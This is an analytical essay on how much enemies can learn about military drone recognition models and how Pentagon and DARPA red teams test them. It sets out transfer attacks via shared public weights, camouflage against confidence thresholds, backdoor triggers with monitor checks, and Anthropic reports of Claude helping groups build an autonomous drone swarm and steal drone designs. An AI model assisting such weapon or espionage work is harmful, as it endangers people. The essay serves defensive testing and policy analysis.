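| Training images | Public collections and the force's own footage | The public collections, and footage that soldiers post online |
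| Autopilot | Open-source software such as ArduPilot | The code, without the makers' settings |

### Boards, software and networks

The board is easy to get, even for a country under sanctions. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* reports that the Jetson module in Russia's V2U drone costs $249 and is meant for developers and students. Nvidia says it does not sell Jetsons in Russia and cannot track resales, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* Ukrainian developers also use cheaper boards, such as the Raspberry Pi Zero and Google's Coral, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarizes an article by the technology writer David Hambling.

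Knowing a drone's computer board helps an enemy guess which network it runs, because the board limits how much arithmetic the network can use. If a board can do 2 trillion operations a second and the drone must process 30 frames a second, the network can use at most about 67 billion operations per frame, which rules out the largest public detectors. But the enemy may not know which board a given drone carries. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukraine's small piloted drones as modular platforms with interchangeable equipment, so two that look alike may have different computers.

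YOLO-type detectors suit these boards because they find and label objects in a single pass over the image. The V2U reportedly runs one, and the TNO researchers used another for their tests on military vehicles. Developers usually publish such detectors with weights trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs showing 80 kinds of object, including cars and trucks but not tanks. An enemy can therefore download one and test, the same day, roughly how a small detector responds to aerial images of his trucks.

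The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and follows a route. One autopilot, ArduPilot, began as hobbyists' software, and press reports identified it in video of the small drones that Ukraine launched at Russian bomber bases in June 2025. An enemy can read its public code to learn how a drone normally behaves when it loses its satellite signal, though the drone's makers may have changed the settings. This could help the enemy bring a drone down but not hide a truck from it.

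Armed forces on several sides have also adapted open-weight language models, which anyone can download. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta said its licence did not allow this. Later that year it opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors, and the American company Scale AI released an adapted version called Defense Llama. Each side can therefore study the kind of model the other adapted.

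### A shared starting point

Makers who start from public weights often keep most of the network and retrain only its last layers. Their finished model is then

f(x) = h(g(x))

The public part, g, turns an image x into a list of numbers describing its shapes and textures, and the private part, h, turns those numbers into labels. Suppose the enemy disguises his truck so that g produces the same numbers for a picture of it, x′, as for a picture of an empty road, z. Then g(x′) = g(z), so h(g(x′)) = h(g(z)) whatever h is. The drone gives the truck the same label as the empty road, even if the enemy has never seen the private layers.

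In practice, the match is only approximate, because the makers may also adjust g and because paint on a real truck cannot exactly imitate an empty road. An enemy learns less from the public weights the more the makers retrain.

Shared training pictures help an attacker for a similar reason. Two networks that learn from the same pictures tend to rely on the same clues, including misleading ones, so a disguise that removes those clues can fool both. In RAND's experiment, attackers who had the training data as well as the architecture cut the model's accuracy to 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for attackers who had only the architecture. RAND's attackers trained their own surrogates, so the result does not measure how much shared starting weights help.

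### Public pictures of military vehicles

Outsiders have had military imagery to train on for decades. MSTAR, an American research programme of the 1990s, produced radar images of vehicles including the Soviet-designed T-72 tank. Anyone can download the public part of the collection, and researchers still use it to test recognition models. The vehicles stood in open ground, however, so a surrogate trained only on MSTAR may be a poor guide to how a truck beside a wood appears on a modern radar.

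In 2018 the Pentagon's innovation unit and America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released xView, a set of satellite images with about a million labelled objects, mostly civilian ones such as buildings and cars. Each pixel covers about 30 centimetres, so a truck 7.5 metres long spans 25 pixels. The same truck would span about 134 pixels at the 5.6 centimetres per pixel that Shrestha and colleagues used for a drone camera. An enemy could use xView to build a surrogate for a satellite's model, but that surrogate would be a poor match for the patrol drone's model.

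Drone footage from Ukraine would fit much better. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence announced a collection of more than half a million hours of labelled footage, some of it infrared, for training recognition models. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that approved users in Ukraine and NATO countries can get it. The company would not disclose where the footage came from. Russia could not order a copy, but it might get one through a careless or dishonest customer.

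Ukraine's government also shares data, under a resolution that officials approved in March 2026, according to Military Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world-first move* (2026). Accounts differ on how much access this gives. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes a portal that gives allied governments and defence companies direct access to more than two million hours of footage. But *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports stricter terms for British companies using Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform with more than 5 million labelled frames. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay.

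The download ban protects the pictures but not everything that a model learns from them. A company that trains a drone's model on the platform has to export the weights before the drone can use them, and the enemy may recover them from a wreck. The number of users is also growing. Fakti.bg's *Modern warfare! The Ukrainian army seeks to use drones* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to a separate government collection, the Brave1 Dataroom. CEPA's *Ukraine’s world-beating combat library opens for business* describes this collection as ordinary and thermal pictures for recognising aircraft and drones, so it would be of little use to someone trying to hide a truck.

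### Claude and the drone swarm

Russian developers can also collect footage without anyone's approval, because Ukrainian units post combat video online. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, describes a group in Russia that did so. Anthropic found that from mid-May 2026 the group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and tests software, to develop a swarm of small attack drones called DronDoc or Serafim.

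The group used a rented computer to train a recognition model on Ukrainian combat footage copied from the internet. The model sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and spared Russian equipment. A small language model on each drone was meant to choose whether to attack, observe or return to base. The group designed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic does not identify the language model or say whether it was public.

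Anthropic thinks the group were probably freelancers with ties to a regional university, rather than a state body. The group claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology funds, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic says it banned the accounts. The group tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, which is still a long way from a working swarm. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service.

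The group wanted a weapon, but an army could use the same method to build a surrogate for testing disguises. Posted video is a biased source for this because units mostly publish their successes. The surrogate's training data would include many trucks that drones hit and few that they missed, though the missed ones are what a commander most wants to know about.

A second case in Anthropic's report illustrates that public parts alone do not make a weapon. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to put an open-source autopilot on a flight computer of the kind found in phones, then test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours, the group asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. However, AI models do reduce the skilled labour that such projects need. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that they could do some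 military and intelligence tasks that used to require scarce experts.

### Parts lists, contracts, patents and papers

Governments and companies publish other details deliberately. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate lists the parts of Russian weapons on a public website, War&Sanctions. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) describes the entry for the V2U, which includes a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer and a single satellite-positioning module. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* adds a Sony light sensor, probably from the camera, and names three suppliers. The list helps other governments enforce sanctions, but it also shows Russia which parts Ukraine has identified.

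An enemy can use a list like this to work out what a camera can see. The width of ground that one pixel covers is

g = H · p / F

Each pixel covers a width of Hp/F on the ground, where H is the drone's height, p is the width of one pixel on the sensor, and F is the focal length of the lens. The sensor's data sheet gives p, and the enemy can measure F on a recovered lens. If p is 3 micrometres, F is 6 millimetres and the drone flies at 100 metres, each pixel covers 5 centimetres, so a two-metre roof poster appears 40 pixels wide. The enemy can then judge whether a printed pattern would be legible, even without knowing anything about the network.

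Contracts and tenders reveal who does the work and what a force lacks. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. DefenseScoop describes the work as a foundation for the agency's part of Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in surveillance imagery. A spy would know from this which company to approach, but not which images Maven's models were trained on. Livingstone reports that Britain, in its invitation to companies that want to use the Ukrainian platform, asks especially for drones that keep working when communications or satellite navigation fail. This suggests, unsurprisingly, that existing drones have trouble in those conditions.

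Officials sometimes publish performance figures as well. Janes, a defence publisher, reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that an automated system trained on Avengers data detects 70 per cent of all targets in real time and handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. If the figure is right, the system misses 30 per cent of targets, but a Russian commander would need the test results to find out which ones.

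Patents and scientific papers reveal more of the design. A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled reader to build it, so a maker who wants secrecy may prefer not to file one. The American government can also order applicants to keep sensitive inventions secret. Researchers have to describe their methods to publish. ChatBIT's developers named the public model they had started from, which is one of the first things a rival would want to know.

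An analyst can also combine documents that reveal little individually. Anthropic describes a user in China who tried to identify a component of a foreign microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, and the component's supplier, days after the weapon became public. The user consulted more than a dozen databases with Claude's help and drafted information requests to the foreign military's programme office. The user wanted to reverse-engineer the weapon and develop countermeasures. Anthropic does not report whether the identification was correct.

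### What the makers can keep private

Practitioners can reply that an enemy with all the public parts still lacks the parts that distinguish a military model. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) reports that a weapons expert at Janes said the Hornet drone's system had learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Russia can download a detector, but not one trained on that footage. The TNO tests on different sensors suggest that the right images can matter more than the right architecture.

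The makers can also keep settings private, such as the threshold that an object's confidence score, between 0 and 1, must pass before the detector reports it. Based on Woo and Lee's outdoor tests from about 40 metres, a roof poster would lower a truck's usual score of 0.9 to between 0.18 and 0.31. A drone with a threshold of 0.4 would always miss the truck, while one with a threshold of 0.15 would always report it. An enemy who doesn't know the threshold can't be sure his poster works, although he can guess that hurried makers kept the default, which is 0.25 in YOLOv5's published detection program.

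The rule for combining sensors may matter even more. Suppose a disguise fools a drone's ordinary camera 60 per cent of the time and, independently, its thermal camera 10 per cent of the time. If the drone reports a truck when either camera finds one, the disguise works 6 per cent of the time. If both cameras have to agree, it works 64 per cent of the time. An enemy who had exact copies of both networks but didn't know the rule would not know whether the disguise was worth using.

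Theft can expose design details that makers keep private. Anthropic reports that a hacking group, whose activity fits public accounts of a Russian espionage unit, stole a company's complete development kit for a drone vision system. In several days, the group, which had Claude's help in its wider operation, recovered the product's architecture, its list of parts, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A development kit is easier to read than a locked chip because its makers write it for other engineers to use.

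Private components also have flaws, and a secret network may have had only a few testers, whereas thousands of engineers have used the popular public detectors and reported their faults. A force that trains its own network from scratch, so that no enemy can download the starting weights, gives up what the network would have learned from public photographs and may end up with a weaker model. RAND's spare models were weaker when each was trained on only a third of the pictures.

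Keeping a network secret does not hide weaknesses that its users notice and talk about. A Ukrainian drone commander who had tested automatic lock-on told Forbes in 2025 that the target had to stand out clearly from its background. Russian drivers could use that information without seeing any code. The technology has improved since, and NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. The drone's maker says its image recognition uses simple tools.

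The threshold is the private part most like Kerckhoffs's replaceable key. The makers can change it in seconds, and an enemy who recovers a wreck learns only the old value. But it has few sensible values, so he can design a disguise that works against the lowest plausible one. The makers cannot keep lowering the threshold to defeat the disguise, because each reduction makes the drone report more bushes and sheds as trucks.

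## How much do military testers let the mock enemy know?

Before an army buys the patrol drone, its testers have to decide whether the people playing the enemy get the weights, the confidence threshold, both or neither. The US military settled a similar question for ordinary software by running two kinds of test in order. Testers first examine the system with its owner's help. Then a red team, a group authorised to play the enemy, attacks it. The second kind of test is meant to be threat-representative, meaning that the red team has the knowledge and tools that intelligence agencies believe the real enemy has.

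### Help first, then an attack

OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), which guides the US Navy's operational test force, follows a six-phase Pentagon scheme. Developmental testers lead the first four phases, while engineers are still building the system, and operational testers lead the last two, judging whether it would work in war.

| Phase | Who leads | What the testers do |
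|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Developmental testers | Work out what protection the system needs |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | Developmental testers | List the places where an attacker could get in |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Developmental testers | Look for faults with the makers' help |
| 4. Adversarial developmental test | Developmental testers | Attack the system while the makers can still change it |
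| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Operational testers | Examine the system in realistic conditions, with its owner's help |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Operational testers | Attack it as the enemy would while its crew tries to carry out a mission |

In rules since superseded, DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's operational test office, described the fifth phase of testing as open and cooperative. Testers read documents, inspected equipment, interviewed staff and scanned for faults. When necessary, their findings could replace reconnaissance in the sixth phase. The red team could then start from the earlier testers' map of the network, which a real intruder might need months to make.

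The procedure therefore uses both assumptions that researchers and practitioners argue about. In the cooperative phases the testers are close to white-box attackers, and in the adversarial phases the red team is supposed to know roughly as much as a real enemy. For the patrol drone, the makers would first hand over the weights so testers could find out how the model fails. A red team would then try to get trucks past it with a public detector, paint and whatever else intelligence analysts think the enemy has.

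Engineers can patch many of the faults that a cooperative cyber test finds in a network. A recognition model, however, nearly always fails against a competent white-box attacker, and no patch removes the weakness. Because the result of the cooperative test is roughly known in advance, the decision to field the drone depends mostly on the adversarial test, and the knowledge that testers give the red team matters more than it does for a network.

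### What the Pentagon asks of AI systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It covers models like the drone's but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Survivability tests must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction attacks.

Its glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, but security researchers use the word for copying a model by querying it. A team that followed the glossary literally could skip the attack that would give the enemy a surrogate model.

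Programme managers must give the testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations are also supposed to make sure that contracts let them obtain the architecture and the trained weights. That is almost everything a white-box attacker needs. But the manual provides for this access so that testers can check the developer's performance claims, and it does not specify how much of the material a red team should use. The testers also withhold an independent set of test images from the developers, so that nobody can train the model to pass.

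The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change a model's output. It recommends adding formal methods, which use mathematics to prove how a system will behave. Testers can prove little about a network without its weights, so this advice also assumes they are fully informed. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods.

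Several officials and agencies share the decision about what the mock enemy knows. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a companion manual, tells testers to use the latest knowledge from the intelligence agencies. An under secretary oversees that intelligence support. Each service's test agency turns this intelligence into a test plan, and DOT&E reviews the plans for the programmes it oversees.

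Testers' estimate of what the enemy knows can go out of date after the test. The Navy handbook suggests that a system may not need another cyber test if its makers have not corrected earlier faults, changes have not opened new ways in, and no new threats have appeared. Suppose the enemy recovers an intact drone a month after the red team failed to beat that type, and the makers have changed nothing since. Whether the drone is tested again then depends on whether somebody counts the loss as a new threat.

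DOT&E also has fewer people to ask such questions. Congress created the office in 1983 to check the services' weapons tests independently. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The order left testing to the services' own agencies, and the Navy's October 2025 handbook still requires testers to run both operational phases and send the data to DOT&E. The cut is more likely to weaken review, because a smaller staff can challenge fewer plans in which a service has given its red team too little knowledge. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened, because few test plans are public.

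NATO has no comparable public procedure for AI. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI, but the public summary does not specify how much a mock enemy should know. In exercises on computer networks, the alliance has tended towards giving the mock enemy full knowledge. In early editions of Locked Shields, an annual cyber exercise run by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, the red team received technical details of the defenders' networks beforehand. This suits an exercise meant to train defenders over a few days, but it does not provide an estimate of what a real enemy would achieve.

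### DARPA's four levels of access

The most direct way to find out how much design knowledge matters is to vary how much the mock enemy has. DARPA plans to do this in SABER, a two-year programme to build a model red team for AI on the battlefield. Its manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. DARPA says on its *SABER* page that the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model.

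The claim fits the lack of public cases of computed attacks in war. But armies have reason to hide successful attacks, and DARPA was making the case for its own programme.

In March 2025, Bastian compared AI testing with cyber testing. All six phases exist for cyber security, but for AI he listed only weak versions of the first three, and no adversarial phase. The Pentagon's manual had made attacks on AI a compulsory part of testing three months earlier. By his account, the Pentagon had no suitable techniques, test grounds or rules for certifying the red teams that would have to carry out those attacks.

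SABER has two exercises. The dates in the table assume that the programme started in November 2025, as DARPA planned, and has kept to its schedule.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Drives itself across rough country to a goal | Completes a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Main sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, lidar, radar and others | Camera, possibly thermal imaging |
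| What the red team tries to do | Lower its average speed | Make the mission fail |
| Planned dates | March to November 2026 | December 2026 to August 2027 |

Each exercise includes four experiments of at least a week each, at the end of its first, third, sixth and ninth months. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Hidden-box is apparently for an attacker with no access at all, who most resembles the commander beside the supply road. The red team can learn from its own trials but cannot discuss them with the team that operates the vehicle.

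DARPA wants the red team to attack more than the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says defenders also have to consider the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. The red team may hack or jam its way in, as long as this makes the AI perform worse. The programme doesn't cover making the systems more robust, but the red team will share what it learns with their operators.

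On this schedule, three of the four ground-vehicle experiments were due by the end of August 2026. DARPA's page listed no results in January 2026, before the first experiment was due. Later results may never appear in full, because the events require Secret clearances and DARPA has to approve anything the participants publish. DARPA also named DOT&E as one of the offices that would take over SABER's methods, two months before Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff.

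### A score that depends on what the red team knows

Bastian proposes to score the red team's effectiveness, R, with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the share of the system's performance that survives the attack, N/B, where B is performance without an attack and N is performance under attack. If the vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 8 under attack, P is 0.4. T is the time the red team needs to produce the attack and C is what the attack costs, both converted to a common scale. The three θs weight the terms by importance and add up to one. A quick, cheap and damaging attack makes all three terms small and R large.

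Suppose the weights are equal, P is 0.4, T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.4, so R is 2.5. Now suppose DARPA gives the red team the vehicle's design, and this cuts T to 0.2 without changing the damage or the cost. The sum falls to 0.3 and R rises to 3.3, even though the vehicle is no easier to stop and the red team is no more skilful.

That is an increase of 33 per cent. Bastian's targets are for R to exceed its score in the first experiment by 10 per cent in the second, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth. A red team that received more design information between the first and third experiments could therefore meet the 20 per cent target without improving its methods. Scores are comparable only between experiments that give the red team the same level of access.

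The weights determine how much the knowledge counts.

| Weights on P, T and C | R without the design | R with the design | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 2.5 | 3.3 | 33% |
| All on P | 2.5 | 2.5 | None |
| 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 69% |

A commander who expects a long war might put little weight on time, because the enemy would have months to work on a disguise. The score would also change if T included the time a real enemy needs to get the design. If recovering a wreck and extracting the model took as much time as knowing the design saves, T would return to 0.5 and R to 2.5.

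Two details in the slides need correcting before anyone uses the formula. For the drone, they give mission success rate as B and mission failure rate as N. If the drone normally succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an attack that makes it fail 60 per cent of the time would give a P of 0.67, and one that makes it fail 30 per cent of the time would give 0.33, so the weaker attack would score better. N should be the success rate under attack, as the slides' own definition implies. The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. In the example, 1/R falls from 0.4 to 0.3 as the vehicle becomes quicker to attack, so a lower figure must mean a higher risk.

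A week of trials may also be too short to show a difference between the levels of access. Suppose the drone flies ten missions against a white-box red team and ten against a black-box one, and its true failure rate is 60 per cent in both cases. The number of failures would still differ by two or more about half the time. The red team will also improve with practice, so if it always starts with less information and gets more later, DARPA won't be able to tell whether knowledge or experience raised the score.

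### A test library and a sceptical committee

In computer-based trials, testers can already vary how much the attacker knows. IBM developed HEART, an open-source library of attacks, for Pentagon testers. In HEART's documentation, *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks* treats white-box attacks as the worst case for the defender. The black-box attacker it describes can submit inputs and see the outputs, and the main measure of the attack is how many queries it needs.

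A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one, so running both on the drone's model would help testers catch a badly run white-box attack. But neither matches the commander by the road, who sees none of the model's outputs. Testers would have to add his case, for example by designing a disguise against a public detector and then trying it on the drone's model.

The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force in 2023 found that white-box attacks, which need unimpeded access to a model, were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems because those systems are already protected. It also found that defences work only against known attacks and often make a model perform worse, and that nobody understood this trade-off well, even on standard research images.

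The committee weakens the first finding in its own chapter by acknowledging that attacks may transfer from other models, and that an enemy who sees only the training data gains an important tool for finding ways to make the system fail. The committee wanted all AI-enabled Air Force systems to use the Pentagon's "zero trust" security, which continuously checks every user and device, but in 2023 the Pentagon was introducing it only on its office and enterprise systems.

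The committee proposed two scenarios for red teams. In one, the enemy cannot get into the network and relies on camouflage and concealment. In the other, the enemy tries to break in and then attacks the model in various ways. Neither includes an enemy who picks up the model from a field, so the first finding is a poor guide for attack drones.

An enemy who has tampered with training data can hide a trigger that makes the model fail only when he shows it a particular sign. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so the National Academies committee suggested that they plant one themselves, make the model fail, and check whether a separate monitor notices. This goes further than a white-box test because it assumes the attack succeeds and measures the response. Testers could do the same with the patrol drone by switching off its recognition of trucks for an afternoon and timing how long the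 operator takes to become suspicious. The committee also suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which a force would hold back for war.

### Two ways to get the enemy wrong

If testers underrate the enemy, commanders will trust the drone too much. Suppose a red team without the model's weights can hide 20 per cent of its trucks, and one with the weights can hide 60 per cent. The force plans on the first figure, but the enemy has recovered the weights from a wrecked drone. If 50 trucks use the road one night, the commander expects to see 40 but sees only 20, and he cannot tell from the video that he has missed the other 30. Intelligence analysts mainly describe enemies they already know about, unlike outside researchers or people who look for faults to earn bug bounties. American analysts and radio users took years to accept how much the enemy in Vietnam could overhear.

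Overrating the enemy can also make a system worse. Suppose the makers retrain the model to resist patterns computed to fool it, and its detection rate for undisguised trucks drops from 90 to 80 per cent. The drone now misses another hundred of every thousand such trucks. If no enemy ever prints such a pattern, the force has gained nothing in return, and the engineers could have spent the time improving detection of trucks hidden under tarpaulins.

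Overestimating what the enemy knows is the easier mistake to notice, because the lost accuracy appears in the next ordinary test and someone has to justify the cost of retraining. Underestimating the enemy may not become apparent until a war, so programme managers will probably complain more often about red teams that know too much than about those that know too little.

Testers can assume different attackers at different stages of a programme. Once they have the weights, a white-box test takes mainly computer time and skilled labour. Painting trucks and flying drones over them is far more expensive, so the intelligence estimate is most useful for choosing which disguises to try outdoors. If the enemy then recovers a drone, testers can return to the white-box results and try the disguises they had left out.

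## Does classification hide flaws from the enemy or from the owner?

Classifying the drone's design keeps it from the enemy, but also from most people who could find its faults. A red team works with the design for a few weeks, while university researchers, rival companies and hobbyists usually never see it. If the owner's testers miss a fault, the first person to find it may be an enemy engineer examining a crashed drone.

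### Anderson's theorem

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, argues that under ideal conditions it makes no difference in the long run whether a design is open or closed. He starts from a known pattern in large programs. Testers soon find the faults that cause frequent failures and then take longer and longer to find the rare ones. If somebody fixes each fault on discovery, then

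E ≈ K / t

Here E is the chance that the next test makes the system fail, t is the amount of testing so far, and K depends on how good the system was to begin with. A system needs roughly 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures. The same holds for an attacker, who is in effect another tester.

Suppose testers with the full design have spent 10,000 hours on a system. An enemy who also has the design will need about 10,000 hours to find a fault they missed. Now suppose neither side has the design, which makes each fault five times harder to find. The testers' 10,000 hours then achieve only what 2,000 hours would have achieved with the design, so an enemy with the design would need about 2,000 hours to find a fault they missed. Without it, he works five times more slowly and again needs about 10,000, because secrecy has slowed both sides equally.

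The result assumes that there are enough faults for averages to be meaningful, that the faults are independent and statistically alike, that testers find them at random, and that the owner fixes each one immediately. Anderson offers the theorem as a way to find out which departures from these conditions matter, and doesn't claim that real systems meet them.

Armed forces depart from them deliberately, because their own testers see the design and the enemy does not. In the example, the testers' 10,000 hours would then cost the enemy 50,000, until he recovers a copy and needs only 10,000. If λ is the factor by which secrecy slows a searcher, it beats openness only while

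λ · t_in > t_in + t_out

where t_in is the time insiders spend testing and t_out the time outsiders would add if they could see the design. Anderson does not make this comparison, but it follows from his formula. He cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. On that estimate, secrecy wins if outsiders would add less than two to four times the insiders' hours, and it stops winning once the design leaks.

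Hours of testing are not equally useful, however. Anderson writes that evaluators paid by a product's maker are often much worse at finding flaws than people who attack the product after its release. In the early 1990s a satellite broadcaster encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer get it legally, worked hard to break the encryption. His most worrying example is the security hardware that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. The banks thought it was strong, but for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry looked at it. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

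The theorem does not apply well to a recognition model. Its makers have to retrain the whole network rather than fix one mistake at a time, and the same weakness often affects many images. The model is closer to an extreme case that Anderson describes, a system with a million faults that each cause a failure once in a billion hours. Such a system fails about once every 1,000 hours, so an attacker soon finds a fault, but a defender who searches for a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of finding the same one. Extra testers therefore help the owner of a model less than they would help the owner of ordinary software, although they can still discover whole categories of failure, such as errors on trucks under tarpaulins.

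### Swire's pit and camera

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, asked why programmers distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it. His *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit works only once, because anyone who survives it or sees a comrade fall can tell others where it is. An intruder can walk past the camera many times without learning that it exists.

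According to Swire, secrecy helps most when an attack is the first of its kind, when attackers learn little from each attempt, and when they cannot share what they learn. In a later version of the model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asked how much disclosure would help each side.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
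| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy makes little difference | Open source: publish |

A missile that a force keeps in storage until the first night of a war belongs in the military box, because the enemy has never faced it and outsiders who read its design could not fly it to test their ideas. Swire's example is an air defence system with several control centres. An attacker cannot rehearse a full assault on it, and probing one part will not reveal how the whole responds. The missile loses some of this protection after the first night, when the enemy has wrecks to study. An attack drone that strikes every day loses it within weeks, because armies share what they learn.

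Secrecy can protect even a sensor that the enemy probes every day, as long as the probes reveal little. The patrol drone over the supply road is like the camera, because the enemy can drive past it a hundred times and learn little. An air-defence radar that switches on and directs fire at each intruder is more like the pit. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, restates his point that secrecy makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

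For defences that reveal themselves, Swire also suggests continually moving the pits so that every attack resembles a first one. The same reasoning supports changing thresholds or models often.

Swire's model doesn't justify leaving a known flaw unfixed. He writes that in wartime it is prudent to assume the enemy knows about any flaw the defender knows about. He also expects government agencies to classify more than they should, because they face no competitors who would gain from their mistakes. The model's main limit is that it ranks each factor only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes. It can show whether a change favors secrecy or disclosure, but not whether five probes a day are too many.

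### Skipjack

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority decrypt them. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. Critics asked why anyone should trust a cipher they could not examine, so the government showed it to five outside experts.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes a review of the NSA's Skipjack cipher by five experts, who met for three days in June and three in July and ran their own tests in between. Dozens of NSA evaluators had already tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The experts could not repeat that work in the time they had, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and evaluated the cipher. They found no significant risk of a shortcut that would be faster than trying every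 key, and concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on its secrecy, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

The government had other reasons to keep Skipjack secret. Anyone who knew the cipher could build devices that worked with Clipper phones but shut the police out, and foreign governments could learn how the NSA designs ciphers.

The experts postponed their verdict on the key-escrow system, the part that gave the police access, because the government was still designing it. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found the first serious flaw in that system in 1994. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) writes that the NSA lent him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results.

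Before each encrypted conversation, the chip sent a block of data that held the conversation's key in a form that only the government could unlock. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt anything until that block passed a check. Blaze found that the check used only 16 bits, so a block of random data had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A device could keep trying random blocks until one passed. The call would then go ahead with strong encryption, and the police would find nothing useful in the block.

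Blaze did not know how Skipjack worked, how the chip computed the check or how it encrypted the block. He learned what he needed from the chip's responses, so classification had not hidden the flaw from an attacker who could make queries. NIST (1994), the American standards agency, replied that the system had met its basic objective, because it gave users secure communications and still allowed lawful wiretaps. That reasoning held for criminals who bought an ordinary Clipper phone, but not for anyone who could build a modified one.

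The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues released their first observations the next day, after several hours' work, according to their *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998). By 2 July they had an attack on a slightly simplified version that needed about 500 chosen messages and a million steps (*Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998). The full cipher scrambles each message in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack that finds the key of a 31-round version faster than trying every key.

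Neither result breaks the full cipher, so the five experts' conclusion held up. But a margin of one round is thin, and five years of classification had kept outsiders from discovering how thin it was. According to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier speculated that the NSA had not known the technique. The agency may also have known it and stopped at 32 rounds because that was just enough. The secret review did well on the cipher, which many skilled people had tried to break. It had not yet covered the escrow system, where one outsider with a borrowed card found the flaw.

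### A missile test that nobody could settle

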